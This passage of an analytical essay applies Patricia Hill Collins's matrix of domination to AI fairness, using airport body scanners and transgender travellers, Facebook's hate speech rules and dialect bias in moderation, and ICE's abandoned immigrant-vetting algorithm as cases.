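Costanza-Chock had worked from Collins's 1990 text, but *The Power Chapter*, the first chapter of D'Ignazio and Klein's *Data Feminism* (2020), uses Collins's later scheme, the four domains of power. D'Ignazio and Klein link the structural domain to laws and policies, the disciplinary domain to the bureaucracies that carry them out, the hegemonic domain to culture and media, and the interpersonal domain to individual experience. Their structural domain is narrower than Collins's, which also includes labour markets and banks. They introduce the domains through the 1990 book without mentioning that Collins added them ten years later, so readers of the two AI literatures find two different schemes called the matrix of domination.

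Their most detailed use of the domains explains why Mexico had no adequate official record of femicides, the killings of women and girls because of their gender. The killings belong to the interpersonal domain. In the structural domain, the law recognised the crime, but no policy ensured that anyone collected data on it. In the disciplinary domain, officials passed responsibility to others, failed to investigate and blamed victims. The hegemonic domain made these failures tolerable. After one student's death in 2017, for example, the Mexico City prosecutor's office publicised her drinking and drug use. María Salguero, working alone and unpaid, filled part of the gap in the data by mapping more than 5,000 cases. A fairness analysis could not have started here because it needs the records that were missing.

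D'Ignazio and Klein also ask who does data science, who benefits from it and whose goals it serves. They argue that teams from dominant groups suffer from a "privilege hazard", meaning that people who have not experienced oppression are poor at recognising it. They report that women held 26% of US computing and mathematical jobs in 2018, though this figure doesn't measure how many more faults a different team would have caught.

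In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) went back to the book's seven principles. Two of these concern power, which data scientists should both analyse and contest. The other five ask them to question binary categories and rankings, treat feelings and bodily experience as sources of knowledge, draw on many perspectives, study the setting that data come from, and credit the work behind a dataset. Klein and D'Ignazio proposed two more principles, on environmental impact and on consent, the second partly because companies train models on people's writing and photographs without asking. They also made economic power central, arguing that corporations had almost completely captured AI research. Costanza-Chock had started from a criticism of profit and added race and gender, while Klein and D'Ignazio did the reverse. Both ended up close to Collins, who had included class from the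 beginning.

One of Klein and D'Ignazio's examples is tenant screening. Landlords can buy automated scores that draw on eviction, arrest and credit records, while tenants have no comparable way to check whether a landlord evicts people unfairly. An auditor could equalise the scores' error rates across every subgroup of tenants without changing this imbalance. Klein and D'Ignazio would rather see tools that serve tenants.

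The matrix had become less prominent by 2024. Klein and D'Ignazio's paper from that year mentions it only once, in the background section, and never mentions the four domains. They describe the matrix as one of several models that explain the "causal mechanisms" of power. In 2017, Collins had expressly declined to make that claim about the domains.

### One case under both schemes

Both routes include Buolamwini's work on face analysis, so it is a convenient test. The facts in the table come from *The Power Chapter*. D'Ignazio and Klein assigned domains to the last three rows, and the other entries are based on the two schemes' definitions.

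| Part of the case | Level | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects Buolamwini's face only when she wears a white mask | Personal biography | Interpersonal |
| An Indigenous veteran hopes the software will fail on them too, in case police scan a protest | Community | No clear place |
| Zimbabwe's government agrees to supply face images to a Chinese company in return for surveillance equipment | Social institutions | Structural |
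| Buolamwini and Gebru audit commercial products | Social institutions | Disciplinary |
| Buolamwini gives talks and publishes poems about biased software | Community | Hegemonic |
| Buolamwini calls for a moratorium on police use | Social institutions | Structural |

The domains are more useful than the three levels for planning a response, because they separate an audit, which changes how companies check their products, from a moratorium, which changes what police may do. The three levels put both under institutions. D'Ignazio and Klein stress that Buolamwini did not stop at the audit. More accurate software can also make surveillance more effective, so a company that corrects its error rates may leave some people worse off.

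The levels make it easier to notice people who reject the goal altogether. A team that asks how a community understands face recognition will come to the veteran's remark early, which changes the question from how well the software works to whether it should work. D'Ignazio and Klein quote the remark and take it seriously, but they did not find it through their four domains, and neither the domains nor the levels would have produced the error rates.

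### Later uses

Some later researchers used the matrix to criticise existing methods. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), on AI in education, draws on Costanza-Chock's essay to object that fairness methods compare groups and neglect institutions. Others applied the principles to particular projects. *Come to us first* (2024) uses the seven principles to study AI partnerships with community organisations, and Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, ran feminist data-labelling workshops with journalists and activists. *AMINA* (2026), on an AI assistant for immigrant nonprofits, refers to "matrices" in the plural and includes legal vulnerability and geopolitical exclusion among them. Collins had allowed for such additions, since she expected other groups to face other systems of oppression.

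It is harder to say whether the matrix can contribute to measurement. In *Apolitical Intelligence?*, Rystrøm (2023) audited Delphi, a language model that researchers at the institute AI2 trained on crowd workers' moral judgments. Rystrøm took questions on social issues from ISideWith, a website that matches US voters with parties, and put them to Delphi as statements. For yes-or-no questions, the audit measured controversy as four times the share of users who say yes times the share who say no, so an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Delphi's uncertainty was unrelated to controversy. Its answers also leaned left. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with Democrats was 0.11 higher than with the site's users as a whole, and its agreement with Republicans was 0.14 lower. Its agreement with eight of the 12 parties differed significantly from its agreement with users overall.

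Rystrøm used Collins's domains to interpret these numbers, which don't depend on her framework. The structural domain covers unequal internet access, which affects who answers questions on such a site. Under the hegemonic domain, a large pool of crowd judgments may outweigh minority views and make the model overconfident. But Rystrøm also gives a technical explanation, that training on human feedback can narrow a model's range of answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The dominance of majority opinion is also hard to reconcile with Delphi's closeness to the Peace and Freedom Party, a small left-wing party. The domains were more useful as a check on the data, because they drew attention to the people missing from the website's figures.

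In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) use the domains to ask whom people blame when a robot makes a mistake. They worry that a robot with a female voice that apologises for every error could strengthen the expectation that women should do the same, and they place this problem in both the interpersonal and the hegemonic domain. They remark in passing that "more accurate models" have replaced the matrix, though they still find it helpful. They name no replacement, so the remark is weak evidence that the theory is out of date.

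Stedtler and Leventi's paper also shows how the theory can change as it passes from one author to the next. They describe the disciplinary domain as tending to avoid responsibility, neglect investigation and blame victims. *Data Feminism* reported these as findings about how Mexican officials handled femicide, and none of them are part of Collins's definition of the domain.

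## What does the personal level add?

Costanza-Chock's essay opens in June 2017, when Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, had to pass through an airport body scanner in Detroit on the way home. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used these scanners, which look for objects hidden under clothing, at nearly every American airport. The story best fits Collins's level of personal biography, though the essay does not assign it to a level, and it describes a failure that is easy to miss in group statistics.

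### An alarm under either button

Before the scan, an officer looks at the traveller and presses a button for male or female. The software compares the traveller's body with its norm for that sex and marks any difference as a possible threat. Officers usually press "female" for Costanza-Chock, and the screen highlights the groin. If they press "male", it highlights the chest.

In Detroit, the scanner flagged Costanza-Chock's groin. An alarm leads to a search by hand, and the officer who does it is supposed to be the same gender as the traveller, so the staff had to classify Costanza-Chock's gender a second time. A male officer said he would do the search. Costanza-Chock objected, and a female officer asked which of them Costanza-Chock preferred. "Neither" would have been an honest answer, but the procedure didn't allow for it. The female officer then did the search in front of a line of other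 travellers.

Costanza-Chock blames the scanner's data and algorithms, which a traveller can't inspect. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated in 2019, neither TSA nor the manufacturer, L3Harris, would explain how the software identified threats. But TSA's own officers support Costanza-Chock's main point. In *Aviation Security*, Sherman (2023) told Congress what the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, heard from officers in 12 discussion groups at four airports. In every group, officers said the scanners alarmed frequently on certain passengers, including transgender people. Lead officers at one airport said that anything that differed from the software's standard would set off an alarm.

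### What an error rate by sex would show

Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through the scanners, none carrying anything forbidden, and officers scan 5,000 as female and 5,000 as male. In each group, the scanners flag all 20 people whose bodies match neither template and 10% of everyone else.

| Scanned as female | Travellers | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body matches the template | 4,980 | 498 | 10% |
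| Body matches neither template | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Total | 5,000 | 518 | 10.4% |

The figures for the male button are the same. An auditor who compares false alarms by recorded sex gets 10.4% for both and concludes that the scanner treats the sexes equally. The 40 people it always flags raise each rate by less than half a percentage point.

Recorded sex is also only the officer's guess. ProPublica spoke to several women who were not transgender but whose breasts had set off the alarm because officers had scanned them as male. The women thought their short hair or baggy clothes had misled the officers. One officer described mentally flipping a coin, asking the traveller afterwards whether the guess was right, and rescanning with the other button if it wasn't. Rescanning helps a traveller who matches one of the two templates, but Costanza-Chock would set off the alarm again.

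The auditor could measure this failure just by adding a third category, because the rate of 100% would then stand out at once. But the auditor needs a reason to add the category, and here a traveller's account provides one. The data are also hard to collect. Someone would have to ask people at a security checkpoint whether they are transgender, and some will not want to tell a government officer.

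### What TSA has changed

TSA responded by removing the categories from the scanner. TSA (2022) announced that the agency was working with the manufacturer on new software and would make screening gender neutral. As a stopgap, officers used less invasive searches from May 2022 when the scanner flagged a sensitive area, according to TSA's traveller page *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*. By June 2023 the new software was running at about 340 airports, and officers no longer had to choose a sex before the scan.

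TSA says the update halved the rate of false alarms. It also told GAO that about 27% of passengers at some 20 selected airports received a pat-down with the new software, compared with about 52% the year before. These figures cover all passengers, so they don't show how much transgender travellers benefited. In 2022 GAO had recommended that TSA collect data on whom it refers for extra screening. TSA then introduced a new form. GAO's *Aviation Security* lists head coverings and wheelchairs among the details on the form, but not gender identity. As of October 2023, GAO considered the recommendation only partially addressed.

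The rules for the search itself later moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 TSA still told travellers that they could state their gender identity and ask for an officer of that gender. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that defined sex as male or female and unchangeable, and in February TSA barred transgender officers from doing pat-downs. One of those officers, Danielle Mittereder, sued the Department of Homeland Security. Her *First Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes an internal TSA document that bases pat-downs on "both the traveler's and officer's biological sex".

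Two news reports support the complaint, which contains only one side's allegations. The Associated Press, in a report on WSB-TV's site, said it had obtained internal documents on the policy from four sources. A TSA spokesperson told Fox News in November 2025 that only male officers may search male passengers and only female officers may search female passengers.

Applied literally, the rule means a male officer searches a transgender woman. That had already happened to some travellers when TSA policy forbade it. Terra Fox told ProPublica that in 2018 two male officers took her to a private room in Albuquerque and told her to pull down her leggings. An audit of the scanner alone would record an improvement between 2022 and 2026 but miss the change in who searches travellers. Following one traveller from the queue to the gate shows both changes.

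Mittereder also describes an effect on a passenger uninvolved in the dispute. A woman in a wheelchair needed a pat-down, which Mittereder was no longer allowed to do, and the woman demanded to know why it was taking so long to find someone else.

### Identity and life chances

Costanza-Chock's two questions about the personal level, on identity and on life chances, need separate answers because a change can improve one without affecting the other. TSA recognised some applicants' identity by adding another gender option to the application for PreCheck, its faster screening programme, but stated that the choice would not affect screening. The new scanner software reduced searches without recognising anyone's identity.

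Databases can also include a person without describing them. The American Association of Airport Executives' *Security Policy Alert* (2025) reports that TSA changed a field for airport badge applicants from "Sex (M or F)" to "Sex". This allows the entry "U" in some cases, such as when an applicant's documents don't give a sex. The badge office can then process the application, but "U" records only that this information is missing.

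The term "life chances" can apply even to a pat-down that lasts a few minutes, because for some travellers the effects last much longer. Allister McGuire, a transgender man, told ProPublica that he didn't fly for five years after a search in St. Louis in which officers had him remove his chest binder. Fox missed her flight because of the search in Albuquerque, and she has to travel often for work.

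The same alarm can also have different consequences for different people, a point that Collins's theory adds to a plain account of bad design. Costanza-Chock expected to be embarrassed in Detroit but not detained or deported, because of white skin, US citizenship and a post at MIT. The essay documents no case of a scanner alarm leading to deportation, so this part of the argument is a plausible warning. There is better evidence that race affects whether the alarm goes off. Officers told GAO that the scanners could not adequately screen some hairstyles, such as heavy braids, and that this set off alarms for some Black women. A Black transgender woman may therefore trigger an alarm at the head, the groin or both.

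### Similar people, similar treatment

Computer scientists have a fairness standard that works without group labels, and at first sight it seems made for this case. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) gives the probability the system assigns to each outcome for person x. D is the distance between M(x) and M(y), and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. The more alike they are, the less their treatment may differ.

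Suppose two travellers carry nothing dangerous. The scanner flags one with a probability of 0.1 and the other, whose body matches neither template, with a probability of 1, so D is 0.9. Whether the scanner meets the condition then depends on how d is defined. If d depends on what the travellers are carrying, it is 0, and the scanner violates the condition badly. If d depends on how far each body departs from the template for the button pressed, it might be 0.9, and the scanner passes.

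Someone therefore has to choose d. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one. The personal level can't produce a number for d either, but it can challenge a particular choice. A traveller whom the scanner always flags can explain that the measure counts an ordinary body as a sign of danger. TSA could reasonably reply that a scanner detects shapes, not intentions, and that it adopted the machines after a passenger hid explosives in his underwear in 2009, so it can't simply set the software to ignore the groin. But the new software was meant to detect more threats as well as cause fewer false alarms, which suggests that the old templates were not necessary for security.

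### Misgendering by language models

Language models also have to describe people, and researchers can test them far more cheaply than airport scanners. Some of these tests look for misgendering, which means referring to someone as the wrong gender, for example by writing "he" about a person who uses "they". Arjun Subramonian and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, examined whether the usual tests for misgendering agree with one another. One type compares the probabilities a model assigns to different pronouns in a set sentence. The other lets the model write freely and checks the text for misgendering.

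Subramonian and colleagues adapted three existing datasets to run both types of test on the same material, and applied them to six models. The two types of test gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases. The researchers also had people assess 2,400 of the generated texts, and found that misgendering involved much more than pronouns. Automatic tests are not designed to capture these other forms. For instance, a model could use "they" throughout and still call the person a businesswoman.

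The study provides little evidence about how often the models of late 2026 misgender people, but it is useful here as a check on the measurements. A developer could report a low rate of wrong pronouns while users still found the model's descriptions of them wrong. The developer would have to ask those users, or read the texts as they would, to find out why.

### Accepting or rejecting the description

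Collins's point about consciousness also applies to AI, because a person may accept or reject a system's description of them. When an airport scanner shows a yellow block over a traveller's groin, the traveller may conclude that something is wrong with their body or, as Costanza-Chock did, with the scanner.

Another of ProPublica's interviewees, a trial lawyer who used her middle name, Olivia, rejected the description out loud. In Fort Lauderdale in 2017, the scanner highlighted her groin, and Olivia told the officer patting her down that the cause was her penis. A supervisor still said a man would have to search her, and when she refused, the officers told her she couldn't fly. They cleared her after she undressed in front of them. Olivia had the concepts to reject the description and was trained to argue, but neither protected her. Rejecting a description is a form of resistance in Collins's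 sense, but it changes the outcome only if someone with authority has to listen.

Consciousness also affects the evidence. People who accept a system's description of them have no reason to complain about it, so any count of complaints will miss them.

### How much one story can prove

An engineer might object that Costanza-Chock's story is one person's account of one trip, told to support an argument. It could be exaggerated or unusual, and a designer who rebuilt a system after every such story would never finish. Collins would partly agree, since she did not exempt such accounts from criticism.

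How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. One well-supported case of the scanner reliably failing someone is enough to refute the claim that it works for everyone. But volunteered stories, however many there are, can't establish that it fails most transgender travellers, because that is a claim about frequency.

Outside evidence can support a single case. ProPublica checked Olivia's account against the complaint she wrote days later, her photographs of the officers and an audio recording from the end of the incident. Officers' descriptions of the scanner's buttons and alarms fit Costanza-Chock's account, although the officers had no obvious reason to help the argument and some insisted that the alarms were not discrimination.

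The figures on frequency are much weaker. ProPublica found that 298 civil rights complaints to TSA between January 2016 and April 2019, or 5% of the total, concerned the screening of transgender people, who make up slightly less than 1% of the population. That suggests a disproportionate problem, but the count also depends on who complains and how TSA classifies the complaints. TSA put Olivia's, for example, in a category labelled "not transgender". Of the 174 people who sent ProPublica their experiences, only 14 said they had filed a complaint. Many of the others didn't know how, feared outing themselves or didn't want to relive the experience. The 174 people chose to respond, so they can't represent all transgender travellers.

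The National Center for Transgender Equality, an advocacy group, came closer to a rate with a 2015 survey. Among respondents who had gone through airport security in the past year, 43% reported a problem related to being transgender. Yet its guide for travellers, *Know Your Rights*, says that transgender people get through security without incident most of the time. Both can be true, because someone who passes through five checkpoints in a year, with a 10% chance of a problem each time, has a 41% chance of at least one.

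TSA could measure the rate directly without questioning anyone at a checkpoint. It could recruit volunteers who had already described their gender and their bodies in confidence, send each through several scanners, and count the alarms. Accounts like Costanza-Chock's would help TSA decide whom to recruit, because testing only men and women chosen to match the two templates would not reveal the problem.

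## What does the community level add?

An airport scanner examines one traveller at a time, so an auditor can count its errors person by person. Social media companies also judge posts one at a time, but a post is usually part of a conversation, and removing it also affects the people who would have answered. Costanza-Chock claims that AI systems foster some communities and suppress others in this way, by automatically enforcing rules about speech. The essay's evidence is a set of rules that Facebook had written for human reviewers.

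### White men and Black children

In June 2017 ProPublica published material that Facebook used to train those reviewers. One slide asked which of three groups Facebook protected from hate speech (female drivers, Black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

Facebook kept a list of protected traits, which included race, sex, religion and national origin. Reviewers deleted slurs, calls for violence and some other attacks on groups defined by those traits. A group defined by two protected traits was also protected, but a group defined by one protected and one unprotected trait was a "subset", which users could attack much more freely. White men were therefore protected, while Black children were a subset because age was not on the list.

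The same logic led Facebook to some odd decisions. It left up a post in which US congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, because he had named only a subset of Muslims. When the Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for a week.

The rule protected Black men and Black women as well as white men, and did not protect children of either race. Costanza-Chock mentions only Black children and white men, which makes the rule sound openly racist. An auditor who checked every combination of race and sex would have found equal protection, so the rule would have passed a subgroup test. The law professor Danielle Citron objected to this equal treatment, telling ProPublica that such color-blindness would "protect the people who least need it". Collins had made a similar argument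 about American law in 2000.

Facebook's head of policy, Monika Bickert, replied that the company wanted standards it could apply consistently worldwide. That is an advantage because thousands of reviewers would disagree about which groups most need protection. But consistency doesn't explain why age was missing from the list. According to a person familiar with the decision, Facebook left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive.

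It is harder to show that the rules suppressed a community. Stacey Patton, a journalism professor who often writes about race, said Facebook deleted about one of her posts a month. Leslie Mac, an activist, said it had banned every one of her Black female friends who wrote about race or social justice. Several of these people kept spare accounts. Some of the deleted posts apparently broke no rule, so part of the problem was how reviewers applied the rules. Reporters chose whom to interview, so these experiences can't establish how often Facebook deleted posts or banned users.

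### The rules since 2017

Facebook added age to its list after the article appeared. Later that year, ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules* pointed out that users could still attack poor children because class was not on the list. Statt's *Facebook is stepping up moderation against anti-Black hate speech* (2020) reported that the company had moved further from neutrality by starting to treat hate speech against Black people as a higher priority than attacks on white people, men or Americans.

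*Hateful conduct*, the policy that Meta (formerly Facebook) had in force in October 2026, protects age when a post mentions it together with another protected trait. It gives some protection to unlisted traits, such as occupation, on the same condition. The table applies the 2017 and 2026 rules to five groups.

| Group | June 2017 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Protected | Protected |
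| Black women | Protected | Protected |
| Black children | Not protected | Protected, because age now counts alongside race |
| Female drivers | Not protected | Partly, if driving is their occupation |
| Poor children | Not protected | Not protected, because poverty is not a listed trait |

Other changes went the opposite way. In January 2025, Meta rewrote the policy and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". Schneide (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, noted that the company had deleted a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. The statement described a harm to a community, and a similar phrase remains only in the definition of slurs.

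The current policy also lets users call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, but not because of their race. It therefore protects a Black transgender woman from this insult when it targets her for being Black, but not when it targets her for being transgender. An earlier version banned comparing women to household objects and calling transgender people "it", but neither example is in the current text.

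The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, in ways that allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. But it also welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, because some of them had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. LGBTQ+ people could therefore benefit from lighter enforcement even as the weaker rules harmed them.

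Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta said it had also halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, answered that a company makes fewer mistakes when it looks for fewer violations.

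Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta disputes that its policy changes had such effects and has rejected the claim that they fuelled antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. The timing is consistent with the critics' view that the changes caused the increase, but it can't prove it.

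### From one post to a conversation

Suppose a platform wrongly removes a share p of acceptable posts. If the errors are independent, a conversation of 20 acceptable posts stays intact with probability (1 − p)^20, which is about 36% when p is 5% and about 4% when p is 15%. Tripling the error rate therefore cuts the chance of an intact conversation to about a ninth.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A word that a system misreads may recur throughout a thread, and suspending one account may remove many posts. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which the platform removes either all of a conversation or none of it.

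| Posts wrongly removed | Average loss per 20 posts | Intact, if errors are independent | Intact, if errors hit whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% | 95% |
| 15% | 3 | 4% | 85% |

The average loss is the same whether errors are scattered or clustered, so an audit that counts individual posts can't distinguish between the two. Scattered errors interrupt most conversations, while clustered errors remove a few entirely. Requiring a conversation to be intact is a strict standard, as many discussions can continue after losing one post. On the other hand, people who expect removals may stop posting, and nobody can count the posts they would have written.

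Rates of 5% and 15% are far above the rate Meta reports for its platforms as a whole. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. The error rate is higher as a share of removals alone. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 91% of removals on Facebook were correct by the middle of 2026, so roughly one in eleven was wrong.

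As with the airport scanners, the error rate can be low overall but high for a small group. If a community writes 1% of all posts and the platform wrongly removes 5% of those posts, Meta's figure could stay below 0.1% while most of that community's 20-post conversations lost at least one post.

The community level contributes the decision to count conversations and a reason to look for the groups whose conversations are most at risk. The arithmetic itself is ordinary statistics and does not come from Collins.

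### Dialect and reclaimed words

Researchers have looked for such groups mainly by studying language. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensiveness. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. The researchers inferred dialect from word choice, so the groups are approximate.

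Sap and colleagues also traced part of the problem to the labels. When they told crowd workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the workers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. A classifier trained on the original labels had learned the workers' misreadings.

Language models brought a less visible form of the problem, bias against a dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models matching texts in African American English and standard American English and asked for judgments about the writer (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty for 28% of the defendants who used African American English and 23% of those who used standard American English. Training on human feedback had taught models to describe Black people favourably when a prompt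 mentioned them explicitly, but had not removed the bias against the dialect.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use for themselves, cause a related difficulty. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) built a test from 109 templates in which LGBTQ+ slurs were not used as insults. Gender-queer annotators judged how harmful each text would be depending on who wrote it. The language models did worst on texts whose writers seemed to belong to the group the slur targets. Their F1 score on these texts, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was at most 0.24.

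Those three studies' findings about particular models are now out of date. A somewhat newer study, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), found bias in every model it tested. Explicitly stating that a person spoke a dialect made the bias worse, whereas similar information had made Sap's crowd workers more lenient. The study examined how models describe people and make decisions about them, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation.

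Meta has meanwhile given newer models much more of the work. Meta (2026) announced systems that it said could adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures" in languages spoken by 98% of people online. The test results it published with the announcement covered scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but not dialect or reclaimed slurs. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June.

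Some employees told the *Guardian* that the change has gone badly, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because the 13% is an average and the overall error rate could fall while errors in one dialect rose. Meta could settle the matter by publishing error rates for samples of posts in particular dialects, labelled by people who speak them.

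### What a community knows

Meta's rules allow people to use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way, provided their intention is clear. Other members of the group may recognise that intention at once, while a reviewer on another continent sees only the slur. Here a decision about a single word depends on the shared context that Collins meant by community. (For advertisements, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* bans slurs in any context, so a publisher could not use one even to promote a book about reclaiming it.)

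Developers can use this knowledge by recruiting people from the community to label the training data, as Dorn and colleagues did for their test. This is probably the most practical thing the community level adds to engineering, and developers can do it without accepting the rest of Collins's theory.

Communities also resist. Collins argues that subordinated groups need lasting collective organisations because individuals can rarely secure their rights alone. She also argues that people create political communities where none exist, as activists in Latin America did when they began counting feminicides themselves. On Facebook, the feminist activist Annie Ramsey founded a group called Double Standards, whose members all reported the same abusive images in the hope of reaching a sympathetic reviewer. This sometimes worked, though Facebook told ProPublica that it limited how often it reviewed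 a single post.

Publicity worked better. Facebook restored Mac's account after a news site wrote about her, and she concluded that the company fixed whatever got attention. People without an audience or a contact inside the company have much less chance of getting help. Even a contact may now be of little use. One Meta employee told the *Guardian* that knowing someone there no longer gets a difficult case to a person who can help.

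### Who speaks for a community?

A sceptic could object that "community" can mean almost anything, from everyone who speaks a dialect to the members of one Facebook group or the three people who came to a meeting. Collins largely agrees. She complains that people use the word with minimal analysis, and notes that it can carry racism and exclusion as easily as inclusion. White supremacists also form communities and object to moderation, so a company can't adopt "support communities" as its goal. It has to decide which communities to restrain, and the community level offers no rule for doing so.

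Collins's 2017 warning against romanticising communities applies to their spokespeople too. Double Standards called on Facebook to remove degrading images of women and to stop deleting posts such as "Men really are trash". Many women would disagree with at least one of these demands, and nobody had elected Ramsey to speak for them. A developer who consults only the most organised members of a group may strengthen those members' position over the rest.

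A team can manage these problems by being specific about whom it consults and how. For a rule about a reclaimed slur, the relevant community is the people the slur targets. The team can recruit widely among them, publish how it chose participants, and report how often they disagreed. If 60% of participants would allow a post and 40% would remove it, that split is itself a finding, which a single label would hide.

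Even well-chosen participants may have no influence. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein (1969) ranked eight ways of involving the public in official decisions. She classed informing, consulting and placating people as tokenism, because officials remained free to ignore what they heard. Citizens had real power only from the sixth rung, partnership, upwards. Collins (2017) saw a similar danger, writing that participatory democracy was under pressure to become a technical project of the state.

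AI projects mostly offer limited forms of participation. Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that developers usually consulted people about particular features but kept the main decisions for themselves. Public bodies can also keep these decisions for themselves. Amsterdam went on to pilot a welfare fraud model that its Participation Council had opposed.

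Meta says that outside experts, academics, NGOs and policymakers help to inform its standards, which is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, has more power because its rulings on individual posts bind the company. In 2026 the Board ruled that a fake video of a British local politician contained hate speech against refugees, and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

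The board's recommendations about the rules themselves are not binding. Meta reports that it has answered 326 of them and committed to implementing 80% of those or exploring whether it could. The board's members are appointed experts, and refugees have no vote on who sits on it or on the rules it applies.

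## What does the institutional level add?

Most AI systems start from decisions that institutions have already made and that engineers often lack the authority to change. Meta, for example, decided what its Oversight Board could rule on before the board heard any cases. The table lists the institutions that Costanza-Chock names at this level, with the essay's examples, and adds a decision that each typically makes before anyone trains a model.

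| Institution | Examples in the essay | Typical decision before training |
|---|---|---|
| Funding agencies | National Science Foundation, Department of Defense | Which problems researchers can afford to work on |
| Large companies | Google, Microsoft, Apple | Which products to build, and what counts as success |
| Investors | Venture capital firms | Which start-ups get money, and how soon they have to grow |
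| Standards bodies | ISO, W3C, NIST | Which formats and tests other organisations adopt |
| Laws | Americans with Disabilities Act | Whom a product has to accommodate |
| Universities | Schools that train developers and designers | What students learn to see as part of an engineer's job |

A fairness analysis takes all six decisions as given. Any of them can cause harm without malice. An investor who wants a hiring tool on sale within six months has more or less ruled out a long study with disabled applicants, perhaps without thinking about disability. The essay doesn't trace any of these decisions in detail. Its one extended example concerns a government agency that wanted to buy a system.

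### Predicting a good immigrant

In January 2017 President Trump signed the first travel ban. According to Lawfare, the order required a uniform screening programme to evaluate how likely each applicant was to become a "positively contributing member of society". In July, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, invited companies to discuss automating that judgment. A coalition letter on the website of the advocacy group People For the American Way quotes ICE's plans. The agency wanted contractors to estimate the probability that an applicant would contribute to society and the national interest, and to assess whether the applicant intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts. Costanza-Chock calls this a "good immigrant/bad immigrant" system.

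The software would have searched Facebook, Twitter and the rest of the open internet. ICE expected it to flag at least 10,000 people a year for investigation, according to *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement abandons machine learning to identify terrorists*, a summary by the campaign group Privacy International.

Dozens of computer scientists, mathematicians and engineers wrote to the department to object. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, they said that, as far as they knew, nobody had defined or tried to quantify the qualities ICE wanted to predict. This is a serious problem for a measure like equalised odds, because there were no correct answers to check the decisions against. ICE could have chosen a substitute, such as income or arrests, and an auditor could then have compared error rates for every nationality. But in choosing the substitute, ICE would already have decided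 what a good immigrant is. Income counts against someone who looks after children at home, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

ICE gave up the plan in May 2018. The Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018) notes that a coalition of civil society groups, including the Brennan Center, had called for its end. Costanza-Chock reports the department's explanation that the system was beyond "present day capabilities", so the campaign may not have been the only reason. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relays a *Washington Post* report that ICE hired a contractor to provide staff instead and renamed the programme Visa Lifecycle Vetting. Costanza-Chock reports 180 new positions for monitoring people from a list of about 100,000, or roughly 556 people for each reviewer.

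After ICE dropped the model, an algorithm auditor would have had nothing left to test, but the government was still reviewing immigrants' posts. Costanza-Chock concludes that visa allocation "has always been an algorithm", one that favours applicants who are white, wealthy, straight and cisgender. The essay gives no figures for this claim, and the metaphor obscures how human review differs from software in practice. A reviewer may recognise a joke that software would miss, but software can monitor far more people than 180 reviewers can. The metaphor still helps keep attention on the rules, which can outlast any particular program.

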